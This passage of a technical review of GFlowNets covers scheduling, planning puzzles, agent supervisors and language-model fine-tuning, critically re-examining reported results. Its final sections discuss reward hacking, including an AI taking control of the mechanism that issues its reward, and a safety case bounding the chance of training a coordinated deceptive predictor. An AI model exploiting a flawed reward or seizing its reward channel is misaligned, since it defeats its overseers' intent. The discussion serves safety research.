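| GFlowNet | 3.21 | 3.05 | 1.78 | 2.11 |

The four methods scored almost the same on the cost model, but with limited bandwidth the GFlowNet's best schedule was 29% faster than PPO's. Schedules with similarly high scores from the cost model could differ in speed by up to a factor of two on the target. The cost model leaves out data transfers, so a varied batch is more likely to include a schedule that needs few of them. With inaccurate running times, PPO did just as well as the GFlowNet. Variety seems to have helped most when the cost model left out something that affects whole groups of schedules.

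The GFlowNet's bandwidth-limited speedup also varied less between runs, with a standard deviation of 0.03 compared with 0.49 for PPO, which did well in some runs and badly in others. But PPO was again trained toward a different target. It used σ = 0.25, because lower values didn't help it, and its entropy bonus shrank during training. List scheduling had only one candidate to test. The experiment is therefore good evidence for testing a varied batch, but weaker evidence that a GFlowNet has to generate the batch.

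Zhang and colleagues also trained on eight real jobs and tested on four new ones. The GFlowNet's speedups on the three targets were 2.71, 1.73 and 1.95, compared with 2.46, 1.55 and 1.80 for the genetic algorithm. PPO did not converge, and its schedules were more varied than the genetic algorithm's but slower on every target, because most of them were poor to begin with.

### Planning puzzles

A language model can also act as the policy. In *Flow of Reasoning*, Yu, Jiang and colleagues (2024) fine-tuned Llama-3 8B to solve puzzles one step at a time. In BlocksWorld, the model has to rearrange stacks of coloured blocks into a given pattern. The state is the current arrangement, and an action is an instruction such as "pick up the blue block".

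A plan receives a reward of 100 for reaching the goal, plus a weighted bonus for each step. If the language model gives a step probability P, the bonus before weighting is −1/log P, which is 1.4 at P = 0.5 and 99.5 at P = 0.99. Unless the weight is small, a failed plan made of high-probability steps can score nearly as much as a successful one. Yu and colleagues found that too large a weight reduced accuracy.

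All correct plans for a puzzle end in the same arrangement of blocks, so sampling final arrangements in proportion to reward would not by itself produce different plans. The backward policy determines how the flow divides among these plans, and Yu and colleagues use a uniform one.

They trained on 15 puzzles of each length and tested on the rest, with 20 attempts at each four-step puzzle and 40 at each six-step puzzle. A puzzle counts as solved if at least one attempt succeeds. The last column gives the average number of different correct plans per solved puzzle.

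| Method | Four-step puzzles solved | Six-step puzzles solved | Different plans (six-step) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Supervised fine-tuning | 42% | 35% | 1.04 |
| Fine-tuning, then PPO | 44% | 25% | 1.08 |
| Fine-tuning, then GFN-CoT | 44% | 41% | 1.05 |
| RAP | 93% | 70% | not reported |
| o1-mini | 100% | 94% | 1.05 |
| Flow of Reasoning | 98% | 78% | 1.33 |

Flow of Reasoning solved far more puzzles than the other fine-tuned models. It also beat RAP, which searches through possible plans at test time, and took 14 seconds per solution compared with RAP's 466. OpenAI's o1-mini solved more puzzles than Flow of Reasoning but rarely found a second plan. Flow of Reasoning's gain in variety was small. It averaged 1.33 different correct plans per solved puzzle, so at most a third of those puzzles had more than one correct plan among 40 attempts.

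The GFlowNet objective can't be the whole explanation, because GFN-CoT is also a GFlowNet method and did little better than ordinary fine-tuning. GFN-CoT treats each word, rather than each action, as a step. Flow of Reasoning also uses a local search, which takes the best plan in each training batch, cuts off its end and completes it again at random. Without this search, Flow of Reasoning solved 54% of the six-step puzzles, and without the bonus for likely steps it solved 47%. Both figures are well above PPO's 25%.

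Other puzzles were harder. In the Game of 24, a player combines four numbers by arithmetic to make 24. Flow of Reasoning solved 48% of 100 puzzles within 20 attempts, with 1.30 different solutions per solved puzzle. Supervised fine-tuning solved 29%, with 1.18, and GPT-4o, a larger model with no special training for the task, solved 59%, with 1.61. Yu and colleagues had to supply correct solutions to train Flow of Reasoning because the model rarely found one by itself. On Rubik's Cubes four moves from solved, Flow of Reasoning succeeded 11% of the time within ten attempts, and PPO less than 1%.

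The skill may also transfer poorly to similar tasks. In *Do GFlowNets Transfer?*, Gupta, Kumar and Gupta (2025) trained language models on the Game of 24 with a GFlowNet method. The models performed significantly worse when tested on the Game of 42, which differs only in the target number.

### Coordinating agents

More recent work applies the idea to AI agents that use tools and other models. *SkillFlow* (Zhang, Shen and colleagues, 2026) trains a "supervisor", a language model with 9 billion parameters, to direct an "executor" whose weights stay fixed. At each step the supervisor can consult a written tip from a library of skills, give the executor an action to carry out, or accept the result and stop. The state is the full history of the task so far. The reward is the quality of the final result, scored from 0 to 1, plus 0.1 to keep it above zero.

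The training loss is trajectory balance, with the error divided by the number of steps before it is squared. SkillFlow also adds a second network, which estimates how likely the supervisor's action was, given the executor's response. SkillFlow treats steps where this estimate differs sharply from the supervisor's own probability as important. Periodically, it compares successful and failed runs at these steps to write new tips, and it deletes tips that attract little flow. In one run it wrote about 63 tips and ended with 11. One of them, for an online-shopping task, is to buy a product that matches only part of the request rather than go back to the search page, because every run that went back had scored zero.

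The table shows success rates on four benchmarks. WebShop simulates online shopping, ALFWorld consists of household tasks described in text, SWE-bench contains real software bugs to fix, and ScienceWorld involves simple experiments that were not part of training.

| System | WebShop | ALFWorld | SWE-bench | ScienceWorld |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Untrained model alone | 32% | 48% | 17% | 26% |
| FlowSteer | 79% | 83% | 44% | 48% |
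| SkillFlow with GRPO as its loss | 82% | 83% | 41% | 39% |
| SkillFlow without the second network | 80% | 88% | 44% | 42% |
| HCAPO | 88% | 92% | 47% | 44% |
| SkillFlow | 94% | 96% | 52% | 58% |

On all 14 benchmarks in the study, SkillFlow beat FlowSteer, a reinforcement-learning system with a fixed skill library, and HCAPO, a reinforcement-learning algorithm that uses hindsight to assign credit to steps. Zhang, Shen and colleagues attribute this largely to sampling in proportion to reward, which keeps several strategies available.

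Their own results give only limited support for that explanation. Without the second network, SkillFlow did about as well as the version with GRPO. Most of the percentages are multiples of 1/128, which suggests 128 tasks per benchmark. If so, this version solved two fewer tasks than GRPO on WebShop, and seven, four and four more on the others. The larger gains came with the second network. (Removing it also takes away the signals for choosing tips, so this isn't a clean test of the loss.)

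The full system also probably does not sample in proportion to reward. Each state is a complete history with only one possible predecessor, so the true backward probability is 1, but the loss uses the second network's estimate instead. When the estimates are below 1, a loss of zero makes the probability of a run proportional to its reward multiplied by those estimates. The loss also averages log probabilities over the words of each action, which changes the target again.

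In the paper's worked example, a successful household task with a reward of 0.86, the logarithm of the flow rises from −2.3 at the start to 48 at the end. In a tree, flow can never increase along a branch, and its logarithm here should have ended at log 0.86, or −0.15. SkillFlow works well on these benchmarks, but its results are not good evidence about exact proportional sampling.

### When actions have random outcomes

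*Stochastic Generative Flow Networks* (Pan, Zhang and colleagues, 2023) gives a small example in which a standard GFlowNet samples incorrectly because an action can have several results. The sampler should reach two outcomes with probabilities 1/3 and 2/3, but a fully trained standard GFlowNet reaches them with probabilities 5/12 and 7/12.

Their remedy is to divide each step in two. In state s, the policy chooses an action a, which leads to an intermediate state (s, a). The environment then chooses the next state s′ with probability P(s′|s, a), which the policy cannot change. Detailed balance becomes

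F(s) π(a|s) P(s′|s, a) = F(s′) π_B((s, a)|s′)

where π is the policy and π_B is the backward policy. P is usually unknown, so another network learns it from observed outcomes.

Pan and colleagues tested this on the usual grid, where the environment had a 25% chance at each step of replacing the chosen move with a random one. Their method came closest to the target distribution, while ordinary detailed balance and trajectory balance missed some of the modes on larger grids. The stochastic version of trajectory balance did worse than the stochastic version of detailed balance, probably because the random moves add noise over a whole trajectory.

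This method still aims at R(x)/Z, which may be impossible to reach. Suppose outcome X has a reward of 9 and outcome Y a reward of 1, so X should occur 90% of the time. One of the two available actions leads to X 70% of the time, the other 40%, and both otherwise lead to Y. No policy can then produce X more than 70% of the time. Jiralerspong and colleagues point out that in such cases the loss can't reach zero everywhere, and the best compromise depends on the trajectories used in training.

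Their alternative, the *expected flow network*, chooses each action in proportion to the expected total reward available after it, and drops the requirement that outcomes occur in proportion to their rewards. In the example, the expected rewards for the two actions are 0.7 × 9 + 0.3 × 1 = 6.6 and 0.4 × 9 + 0.6 × 1 = 4.2. The policy therefore takes the first action 61% of the time, and X occurs 58% of the time. Always taking the first action would produce X 70% of the time. On a tree, the expected flow network's solution always exists and is unique.

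The same method can play games if it treats the opponent as part of the environment. Jiralerspong and colleagues give a win a reward of e^λ, a draw 1 and a loss e^(−λ), where λ sets how much winning matters (it is not the regularization weight). They found that a player trained this way sometimes passed up an immediate win for a move with many possible continuations. With λ = 1, for example, a winning move has a flow of about 2.7. If the only other move leads to a position where the player has ten options that all end in a draw, that move has a flow of 10, so the player takes the win only 21% of the time.

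Their correction divides each reward by the number of options the player had at each of its turns. In the example, this raises the chance of taking the win to 73%, and a larger λ raises it further. With the correction, the method found over 80% of the optimal moves in Connect-4 and beat the game-playing program AlphaZero in tournaments.

### Choosing among plans or acting on one

Zhang and colleagues drew 1,000 schedules and discarded 999 of them, so poor draws wasted only some computing time. A player, however, has to make the move it draws, so it cannot discard the 27% of draws that miss a win.

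Suppose four plans have the same rewards as the four molecules in the earlier example. One draw in proportion to reward gives the best plan 40% of the time. Ten draws include it 99.4% of the time, and someone who can measure the plans accurately before acting will then find it. Without a way to compare the plans, ten draws are no better than one, and taking the plan with the highest predicted reward would give a better result on average if the predictions are right.

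The puzzle results from Flow of Reasoning also depend on having many attempts. Solving 78% of puzzles within 40 attempts is compatible with an average success rate of 4% per attempt. That is fine for BlocksWorld, where a program can check each plan before execution, but a robot that carried out the first plan it sampled might fail most of the time.

SkillFlow's stated target would be risky for the same reason. A fully successful run has a weight of 1.1 and a complete failure 0.1. If there were 100 ways to fail for each way to succeed, an exact sampler would fail about 90% of the time. A higher β would reduce this risk. An agent can also take the most likely action instead of sampling one, as Zhang, Shen and colleagues did when they evaluated their system on one code benchmark.

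When there is time to compare candidates, the final choice should be based on better information than the training score. If Zhang and colleagues had picked a schedule using the cost model alone, they would have preferred PPO's best (3.28) to the GFlowNet's (3.21). The GFlowNet's advantage appeared only when they measured a hundred candidates on the target.

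## Whether language models keep more diverse answers

A language model writes from left to right, one token (a word or part of a word) at a time, so only one path leads to each text and there is no bias from counting multiple paths. Researchers use GFlowNet losses for language models because reinforcement learning tends to make a model's answers more alike. *Selective Expert Guidance for Effective and Diverse Exploration in Reinforcement Learning* (2025) reports that in tests with Qwen2.5-7B, an open model with 7 billion parameters, ordinary on-policy training did not raise the share of problems solved within 32 attempts, and sometimes lowered it.

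### Sampling hidden reasoning

Hu, Jain and colleagues (2023), in *Amortizing Intractable Inference in Large Language Models*, applied GFlowNets to the reasoning that a model writes before it answers. For a question x with a known answer y, they want to sample reasoning c from the posterior distribution

p(c | x, y) = p(c | x) p(y | x, c) / Σ p(c′ | x) p(y | x, c′)

A pretrained language model can calculate the numerator for any piece of reasoning, but the denominator is a sum over every possible text, which is infeasible to compute. The numerator therefore serves as the reward. Suppose the model writes one line of reasoning 30% of the time and then reaches the right answer 10% of the time, and writes another 5% of the time and then reaches the right answer 90% of the time. Multiplying these probabilities gives rewards of 0.030 and 0.045, so the posterior favors the second over the first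 by 60 to 40.

The policy starts as a copy of the language model. Since a text can end after any token, Hu and colleagues use a form of subtrajectory balance that needs no separate estimate of flows. The flow through a partial text must be R/q, where R is the reward for ending the text there and q is the probability that the policy does so.

They first prompted GPT-J, a model with 6 billion parameters, for a random integer between 0 and 100. The KL divergence between its numbers and a uniform distribution was 3.37, which is as concentrated as choosing evenly among three or four numbers. PPO trained the model to give valid numbers but left them just as skewed, because a reward that was equal for all valid numbers did not push the model to change their proportions. GFlowNet training reduced the divergence to 0.0001. Much of this difference comes from the training target. The GFlowNet's reward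 was the uniform distribution itself, whereas a KL penalty would have preserved the starting model's skew among valid numbers.

Hu and colleagues measured diversity more directly by having GPT-2 XL continue sentences. They drew eight continuations per prompt and calculated how much they differed in meaning. At low temperatures, the GFlowNet found more likely sentences than diverse beam search, a method that extends several different candidates in parallel. With five times the computation, beam search found sentences that were about as likely but noticeably less varied.

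Their largest gains were in accuracy. GPT-J had to add and subtract several numbers with a calculator that handles only two at a time. The training data had 50 worked examples and 1,000 questions with only final answers, and none involved more than four numbers.

| Method | 3 numbers | 4 numbers | 5 numbers |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 worked examples in the prompt | 35.5% | 21.0% | 10.5% |
| Supervised fine-tuning | 72.1% | 19.6% | 12.8% |
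| PPO | 30.6% | 13.7% | 5.6% |
| GFlowNet | 95.2% | 75.4% | 40.7% |

The GFlowNet could also learn from questions that came without worked steps, which supervised training on worked steps can't use. In a second task, the model classified sentences about films as factual or opinion. With 20 labelled examples, the GFlowNet was right 81.1% of the time and supervised fine-tuning 69.1%. With 50 examples, supervised fine-tuning was slightly ahead, by 89.7% to 87.7%. The GFlowNet therefore seems most useful when labelled examples are scarce. These results don't measure how many different lines of reasoning the model kept.

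### Training from a shared buffer

Most reinforcement-learning systems for language models alternate between writing answers and updating the model, so some processors are always waiting. *Trajectory Balance with Asynchrony* (Bartoldson, Venkatraman and colleagues, 2025) runs the two steps at the same time. Several processors write answers with slightly outdated copies of the policy, while another trains on the stored results. Trajectory balance suits this setup because it can learn off-policy. The method estimates log Z separately for each batch of answers, as in the log-partition variance loss.

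On GSM8K, which consists of school arithmetic problems, the accuracy of a model with a billion parameters rose from 40.3% to 54.6% after 82 minutes of training on four processors. VinePPO, the only method with comparable accuracy, took nearly 50 times as long. Training a model to summarize Reddit posts was about five times as fast as with a rival asynchronous method. Old data contributed little on GSM8K, where 95% of the draws favoured the newest answers and accuracy fell if that share was too low.

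Bartoldson and colleagues measured diversity only in automated safety testing, in which one model writes prompts meant to provoke harmful replies from another. When GPT-2 wrote the prompts, the average distance in meaning between them was 0.65 for an earlier, slower GFlowNet method and between 0.42 and 0.49 for theirs. When a Llama model wrote them, the distance was 0.32 for the earlier method and between 0.35 and 0.37 for theirs. Both methods use trajectory balance, so this is a comparison of training systems, not of GFlowNets with reinforcement learning.

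Their stated target is the usual KL-regularized one. On GSM8K they lowered λ to 0.004 during training. At that value, the target multiplies the reference model's odds of a right answer over a wrong one by e^250. Lower values tended to improve accuracy until training became unstable at around 0.003. This target removes wrong answers almost completely, but it doesn't make the right ones more varied than they were under the reference model.

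### The FlowRL loss

Zhu, Cheng and colleagues (2025), in *FlowRL*, adapted trajectory balance to long mathematical reasoning, with answers of up to 8,000 tokens. They argue that PPO and GRPO neglect valid but less common solutions, and that matching a distribution of rewards would preserve them. For an answer y with L tokens, their loss is

w × ( log Z(x) + (1/L) log π(y|x) − (1/L) log π_ref(y|x) − β r̂(x, y) )²

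Each term has its own job:

- **log Z(x)** comes from a small network with three layers, which reads the language model's internal representation of the question. It starts from random weights.
- **The two log probabilities** compare the policy with the reference model. Both are divided by L because the sum over thousands of tokens otherwise causes enormous gradients.
- **r̂** is the reward after subtracting the average for a group of eight answers to the same question and dividing by the standard deviation. If four of the eight are right, each right answer gets 1 and each wrong one −1.
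- **β** is the inverse temperature, set to 15.
- **w** is an importance weight for answers written by a slightly older policy. Training keeps it within fixed limits and treats it as a constant in the gradient.

Zhu and colleagues tested FlowRL on six mathematics benchmarks, averaging over 16 attempts at each problem. With a 32-billion-parameter model, FlowRL scored 48.4%, PPO 43.3% and GRPO 38.3%. With a 7-billion-parameter model, FlowRL scored 35.6%, PPO 32.0% and GRPO 32.5%. The main exception to FlowRL's lead was AMC23, a set of problems from an American school competition, where the smaller FlowRL model scored 54.5% and GRPO 64.5%. On programming problems from LiveCodeBench, FlowRL solved 37.4% on an average attempt, PPO 35.1% and GRPO 32.8%.

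The gains were sensitive to the settings. Without the importance weight, the 7B model's score fell to 26.7%, well below GRPO's. Setting β to 5 gave 31.3%, also below GRPO, while β = 10 gave 34.4% and β = 30 gave 35.1%. A lower β should allow more variety because it flattens the target, so the higher accuracy at β = 15 doesn't obviously come from a broader distribution.

### Replacing Z with noise

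*GFlowRL* (Liu, Xu and colleagues, 2026) tested whether the learned Z had any effect by replacing log Z at every step with a random number drawn from a normal distribution with mean 0.5 and standard deviation 1. The 7B model's average score rose slightly, from 35.6% to 36.2%. The 32B model's fell from 48.4% to 44.7%, so the learned Z may have helped at that size.

In FlowRL's public training logs for the 7B model, they also found that the gradient's norm, a measure of its size, exceeded a million in 55 of 421 steps. GRPO's gradient norm stayed below 6.2. They attribute the large gradients to the Z network, which has to learn its task from scratch in a few hundred steps, while the policy starts from a fully trained language model.

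In a synthetic test, the target was a mixture of three separate Gaussian peaks. After 500 steps, GRPO had settled on one peak. FlowRL's samples were nearly uniform, with or without the random Z, so it had barely begun to learn the target. If this small test is any guide, FlowRL's accuracy in mathematics is unlikely to come from matching a distribution.

GFlowRL replaces the network with the average, over a group of answers, of

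β r(y) + log π_ref(y) − log π_old(y)

where π_old is the policy that wrote them. Apart from using the result as a fixed number in the update, this is the batch estimate that Bartoldson and colleagues had already used. GFlowRL also limits the *flow gap*, the amount by which an answer misses the balance condition, so that no single answer can dominate an update.

GFlowRL scored 40.9% with the 7B model and 50.4% with the 32B model. It also trained stably on two Qwen3 models, with 30 billion and 235 billion parameters, that activate only part of their network for each token. FlowRL did not converge on either. On the 30B model, GFlowRL averaged 78.3%, compared with 75.8% for GRPO and 74.5% before training. On the 235B model, GFlowRL scored 83.4%, GRPO 82.4% and the untrained model 81.3%. GFlowRL's lead over GRPO was only one point on the 235B model, compared with 8.4 points on the 7B model, partly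 because strong models leave less room for improvement. GFlowRL may have improved further with more training on the 235B model, since it trained for only 30 steps and GRPO for 100.

### What dividing by length does to the target

Both papers contrast matching a distribution with maximizing a reward. But once the reference model is in the loss, the distribution is the one that KL-regularized training already aims at. Zhu and colleagues show that their objective, before they divide by length, amounts to maximizing

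β E[r] + E[log π_ref] + H(π)

where E is the average over the policy's answers. They present the entropy term H(π) as a move beyond reward maximization. However, the last two terms together are exactly −KL(π ‖ π_ref). Dividing everything by β gives the familiar objective with λ = 1/β, or about 0.067.

Dividing by length then changes the target considerably. Setting the bracket in the loss to zero gives

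log π(y) = log π_ref(y) + L(β r̂(y) − log Z)

and therefore

π(y) = π_ref(y) exp(Lβ r̂(y)) / Z^L

If every answer has the same length L, Z^L is the same for all of them and cancels, leaving the KL-regularized target with Lβ in place of β. For answers of 1,000 tokens, an inverse temperature of 15 becomes 15,000, and λ falls from 0.067 to 0.00007. The target then multiplies the odds of a right answer with r̂ = 1 over a wrong one with r̂ = −1 by e^30,000, so it nearly maximizes reward. If the checker only marks answers right or wrong, the target is practically the filtered model, which keeps the reference model's proportions among correct answers. If the checker gives finer grades, a difference of 0.01 in r̂ multiplies the odds by e^150, and almost all the probability goes to the best answer.

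Liu and colleagues derive the same result for equal lengths. They consider the distortion mild in practice because answers in the same group usually have similar lengths. That argument addresses the effect of unequal lengths but not the much sharper target.

The effect of unequal lengths isn't always mild either. Suppose the reference model is right 10% of the time, and half of its correct answers have 500 tokens and half 1,000. Wrong answers have practically no weight in the target. Let u = exp(500(βr̂ − log Z)) for a correct answer. The loss then multiplies the probability of each short correct answer by u and of each long one by u². The total must be 1, so

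0.05u + 0.05u² = 1

The positive solution is u = 4. Short correct answers get 20% of the probability and long ones 80%, although both have the same reward and had equal shares under the reference model.

Neither effect is a reason to expect more variety than ordinary KL-regularized training produces. To make rare correct answers more common relative to frequent ones of the same length, a developer would have to change the target, as MARA and inverse probability scaling do.

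### What else could explain the gains

Real runs stop long before the loss reaches zero, so the direction of the updates may matter more than the final target. For a single answer, the gradient of the FlowRL loss is

(2w/L) × δ × ∇log π(y)

where δ is the expression in the bracket. At the start of training, the policy is the reference model, so the log probabilities cancel and δ = log Z − βr̂. Each update therefore changes an answer's log probability in proportion to (βr̂ − log Z)/L. GRPO's first update is proportional to r̂/L. They differ only in overall scale and in the log Z term, which acts mainly as a baseline.

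The two remain similar for a long time. Even if training makes a 1,000-token answer e^100 times as likely as it was under the reference model, the log-probability terms contribute only 0.1 to the bracket, while the reward term is around 15. The reference model therefore barely constrains the policy. The large reward term also helps explain why random noise could replace Z, since noise with a standard deviation of 1 is small by comparison.

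GRPO and FlowRL do differ in how they treat older answers. GRPO stops training on a token once its probability has moved beyond a set range in the intended direction, while FlowRL limits the importance weight but keeps training on the token. In *Let the Batch Decide, On- or Off-Policy* (2026), widening GRPO's range from 0.2 to 0.6 raised a 4-billion-parameter model's accuracy at least fivefold on every test, for example from 10% to 57%. Those runs trained on very short answers and tested on long ones, so the effect may be smaller elsewhere. Still, the choice of GRPO settings could easily account for a difference of a few points.

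GFlowRL's limit on the flow gap may bring it even closer to ordinary reinforcement learning. With β = 8, 16 answers per question and rewards of 0 or 1, any group that contains both right and wrong answers starts with gaps of at least 0.5. If the limits are the 0.2 and 0.28 listed in Liu and colleagues' settings, all of these gaps exceed them, so early updates would depend on whether an answer was right but not on the size of its gap. This would fit their finding that accuracy hardly changed for values of β between 1 and 10. They prove that the limit does not change the ideal solution, but the model is far from that solution for most of training.

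GFlowRL scored 40.9% with the limit and 37.0% without it, a 3.9-point difference that accounts for most of its 5.3-point lead over FlowRL. The limit's effect may be smaller, though, because Liu and colleagues trained their ablations for 100 steps, and the standard version scored 38.2% in another ablation. If the 40.9% comes from a longer run, the fair difference is 1.2 points.

Two other GFlowNet losses did worse than GRPO in the same paper. The log-partition variance loss scored about 25%, and the Flow of Reasoning loss, which uses one shared Z, scored 29.5%. A GFlowNet objective is therefore not enough by itself to beat GRPO.

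The comparison between GFlowRL and its rivals is not well matched either. The 7B scores for GRPO, PPO and FlowRL match those in the FlowRL paper to the second decimal on every benchmark. Yet the GFlowRL paper lists different settings, with 16 answers per question instead of eight, a filter that selects groups by accuracy, and a narrower choice of tokens during evaluation. These changes could improve scores whichever loss is used. The two papers also share two authors, Xiaodong Liu and Jianfeng Gao, so GFlowRL isn't an independent replication.

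The gains also vary widely across benchmarks. This table averages the three competition sets (AIME 2024, AIME 2025 and AMC23) separately from MATH-500, Minerva and Olympiad.

| Method | 7B, competitions | 7B, other three | 32B, competitions | 32B, other three |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GRPO | 29.3% | 35.7% | 38.2% | 38.5% |
| PPO | 26.7% | 37.3% | 41.2% | 45.3% |
| FlowRL | 26.9% | 44.3% | 39.9% | 56.9% |
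| FlowRL with random Z | 28.0% | 44.3% | 42.1% | 47.4% |
| GFlowRL | 31.6% | 50.3% | 39.7% | 61.1% |

On the competition problems, FlowRL scores lower than GRPO at 7B and lower than PPO at 32B. Nearly all of its advantage comes from the other three sets. If its main benefit were keeping several solution methods, we would expect FlowRL to help with hard competition problems too.

The format of the answers may be part of the explanation. The training problems and AIME problems have whole-number answers, whereas MATH-500 also has fractions and formulas. Training could make a model worse at writing those in a form that the checker accepts. Consistent with this, GRPO more than doubled the 32B model's score on AMC23 but reduced its score on Minerva from 27.0% to 19.0%. FlowRL may therefore preserve useful abilities of the starting model, which would be a different advantage from finding more solutions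 to the same problem.

### Measuring the variety of answers

Zhu and colleagues measured diversity by having GPT-4o-mini rate each set of 16 attempts at an AIME problem from 1 to 5. A score of 1 means that at least 14 attempts use essentially the same approach, and 5 means that no approach accounts for more than three. FlowRL scored nearly twice as high as PPO, which scored highest among the other methods they compared. Liu and colleagues used the same scale and reported 3.93 for GFlowRL, 2.64 for FlowRL, 1.21 for GRPO and 1.15 for PPO.

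These large differences are the best evidence that the new methods produce more varied answers. But the judge rates wrong attempts along with right ones, so a model that failed in 16 different ways would get the highest score. Even the 32B FlowRL model got fewer than a quarter of its AIME attempts right, so most of what the judge read was wrong. Neither paper reports a score for the starting model, which would show whether training preserved variety or added it. The judge must also decide what counts as a different approach, and it is told to look for even subtle differences.

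Zhu and colleagues also compare two answers to a geometry problem. GRPO's answer applies the same inequality three times without making progress, while FlowRL's assumes that two sides of a box are equal and solves the resulting cubic equation. This comparison shows that FlowRL's answer is less repetitive, but it doesn't show that FlowRL produces a wider variety of answers.

Repeated attempts offer a check that doesn't need a judge. If a model tries different approaches, its later attempts should solve problems that its first one missed. The two papers together report these results for a 7B model on LiveCodeBench:

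| Method | Average attempt | Within 16 attempts | Gain in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Starting model | 30.7% | 49.5% | 19 |
| GRPO | 32.8% | 52.3% | 20 |
| PPO | 35.1% | 54.5% | 19 |
| FlowRL | 37.4% | 56.3% | 19 |
| GFlowRL | 38.6% | 58.1% | 19 |

All five gain about the same from extra attempts. The GFlowNet methods solve more problems, but mainly because each attempt is more likely to be correct. This check would not detect whether a model finds several different correct solutions to the same problem.

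A comparison on 408 problems from the programming site Codeforces looks more favourable. With 16 attempts per problem, a 14B GFlowRL model solved 257 and DeepCoder solved 151. DeepCoder started from the same model and used an improved version of GRPO. It solved only two problems that the GFlowRL model did not. But in one published example, DeepCoder produced no runnable program for a problem that needs only a line of arithmetic. Some of the gap may therefore come from answers that ran too long or never reached the code.

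The effect of sampling temperature on a model's score is another indirect sign of its diversity. A higher temperature flattens the next-token probabilities, which has little effect on a model that is already almost certain of each token. When Zhu and colleagues raised the temperature from 0.6 to 1.0, the average score fell by 4.8 points for the untrained 7B model, 0.3 for GRPO and 0.8 for FlowRL. If these drops reflect how concentrated each model's probabilities are, FlowRL keeps slightly more randomness than GRPO but much less than the model it started from. Training may also have made the models more robust to unusual tokens, which could explain the smaller drops.

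The clearest tests use problems for which researchers know every correct answer. *Rooted Absorbed Prefix Trajectory Balance with Submodular Replay for GFlowNet Training* (2026) uses an arithmetic puzzle of this kind, and measures how many of the exact solutions a model finds and how far its distribution is from the full set. It compares only GFlowNet losses, on a model with a billion parameters, so it doesn't show how those losses compare with GRPO.

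Sinha and colleagues, who work independently of the FlowRL group, made that comparison in the HypoSpace tests described earlier. FlowRL beat GRPO on only one of three tasks, and narrowly. The model was small and its answers were short, so FlowRL might do better on long reasoning. But the tests count distinct correct answers directly, and they show no general advantage for FlowRL.

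## Whether proportional sampling protects against a flawed reward

People hope that a proportional sampler will produce varied samples and also exploit errors in its reward less than a maximizer would. In their work on hidden reasoning, Hu and colleagues write that diverse sampling can help prevent reward hacking and overfitting to a misspecified target.

A simple case shows why proportional sampling might protect against a flawed reward. Suppose a task has 10,000 sound outputs that each receive a reward of 1, and 10 worthless outputs that each mistakenly receive a reward of 10. A policy that maximizes reward produces a worthless output every time. A proportional sampler does so only about 1% of the time, because the worthless outputs have a total reward of 100, compared with 10,000 for the sound ones.

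More computing power also affects the maximizer and the sampler differently. A weak maximizer may never find any of the ten overrated outputs, but a more thorough search will, and finding one is enough for the maximizer to choose it. The sampler's target is a fixed distribution, so better training brings the overrated share of its samples closer to 1% but not beyond it.

### Aiming at a posterior

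Yoshua Bengio, one of the inventors of GFlowNets, has built a research programme partly on this difference. Bengio, Cohen and colleagues (2025), in *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks*, propose a "Scientist AI", which would explain and predict the world without pursuing goals in it. Its target is a Bayesian posterior, which gives the probability of each theory in light of the data. The proposal works as follows:

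1. A *world model* generates theories that could explain the data. The weight of a theory is its prior multiplied by its likelihood. The prior favours short theories and falls exponentially with each extra bit needed to write the theory down. The likelihood is the probability of the data if the theory is true.
2. A neural network learns to sample theories in proportion to this weight. GFlowNet losses are one way to train it.
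3. A second network, the *inference machine*, answers questions by averaging the predictions of all the theories, weighted by their posterior probabilities.
4. The system can then act as a guardrail for other AI systems, blocking any action whose estimated probability of harm is too high.

Suppose two theories fit the data equally well, and the second takes two more bits to write down. If each extra bit halves the prior, the posterior is 80% for the first and 20% for the second. The first predicts that an action is harmless, and the second predicts a 90% chance of harm. A system that keeps only the more probable theory estimates no risk. Averaging over both gives an 18% chance of harm, so a guardrail with a threshold of 1% would block the action.

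The argument about computing power is that more of it brings the network closer to the right answer, because the posterior is the only distribution with zero training loss. With an ordinary reward, more computing power may instead allow a system to discover an exploit, such as taking control of the mechanism that issues the reward.

This argument depends more on the posterior than on proportional sampling. A sampler with a flawed reward also has a unique target, and more computation brings it closer to that target, including its errors. If an undertrained sampler has not yet found the ten overrated outputs, further training makes it worse. The posterior is a better target because it is by definition the correct answer, given the prior and the data. But the weights may still contain errors, because Bengio and colleagues expect to use the inference machine to estimate likelihoods, and its mistakes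 could make a theory look better or worse than it is.

The sampler can also miss a theory altogether, because training can't enforce balance in regions it never visits, as *Rethinking GFlowNet Training* notes. In the example, missing the second theory would reduce the estimated risk from 18% to zero. Bengio and colleagues acknowledge this problem and suggest giving the system all existing scientific theories as hypotheses. They also note that researchers have tried these methods only on short theories in particular domains.

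### LawZero's safety case

LawZero, the nonprofit behind the Scientist AI, published a formal safety case in July 2026. LawZero's *An AI that Predicts but has no Hidden Agenda* (2026) describes the aim as honest prediction by a system with no goals of its own. The full argument is in *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor* (Bengio, Richardson and colleagues, 2026).

The predictor would learn from a fixed set of statements. Each one either records a direct measurement, computation or proof, or records that somebody made a claim. The predictor has to infer from "this author wrote that the drug is safe" how likely the drug is to be safe, instead of learning to write such sentences. Its training must also be *consequence-invariant*, meaning that developers may not reward or select a predictor for what happens after they deploy its predictions.

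The central theorem concerns harms that would require many coordinated errors, such as repeatedly calling the steps of a dangerous plan safe. It groups possible predictors by their training loss and bounds the probability that training produces a dangerous one:

P(dangerous) ≤ C × R

R is the largest share of dangerous predictors at any level of loss before training. C is the largest factor by which training can multiply that share within a level. If R were one in a billion and C were 1,000, the probability would be at most one in a million. Bengio and colleagues argue that R is tiny because coordinated deception is a rare pattern, and that C is small because nothing in training rewards that pattern. These arguments are plausible, but the bound depends on R and C, and nobody knows what they would be for a real system. The paper also sets out requirements for labelling the statements but doesn't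 provide a finished method.

The theorem does not cover accidental, uncoordinated mistakes caused by too little data or computing, such as overrating a single molecule or answer. The safety case also depends on the source of the training signal. A GFlowNet trained on human approval scores would not meet the safety case's requirements, however accurately it sampled.

### How often a sampler picks an overrated output

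Most GFlowNets have an ordinary reward, and the 1% in the opening example is easy to overturn. Suppose there are K overrated outputs with reward h and M sound ones with reward s. Adding up the weights gives the odds of an overrated output against a sound one:

- (K/M) × (h/s)^β if the target is R^β
- (K/M) × exp(β(h − s)) if the target is exp(βr)

The overrated share is the odds divided by one plus the odds. The first factor says how rare the exploits are, and the second says how strongly the target favours them. With h = 10, s = 1 and 10,000 sound outputs, this gives:

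| Overrated outputs | Target | Odds | Overrated share |
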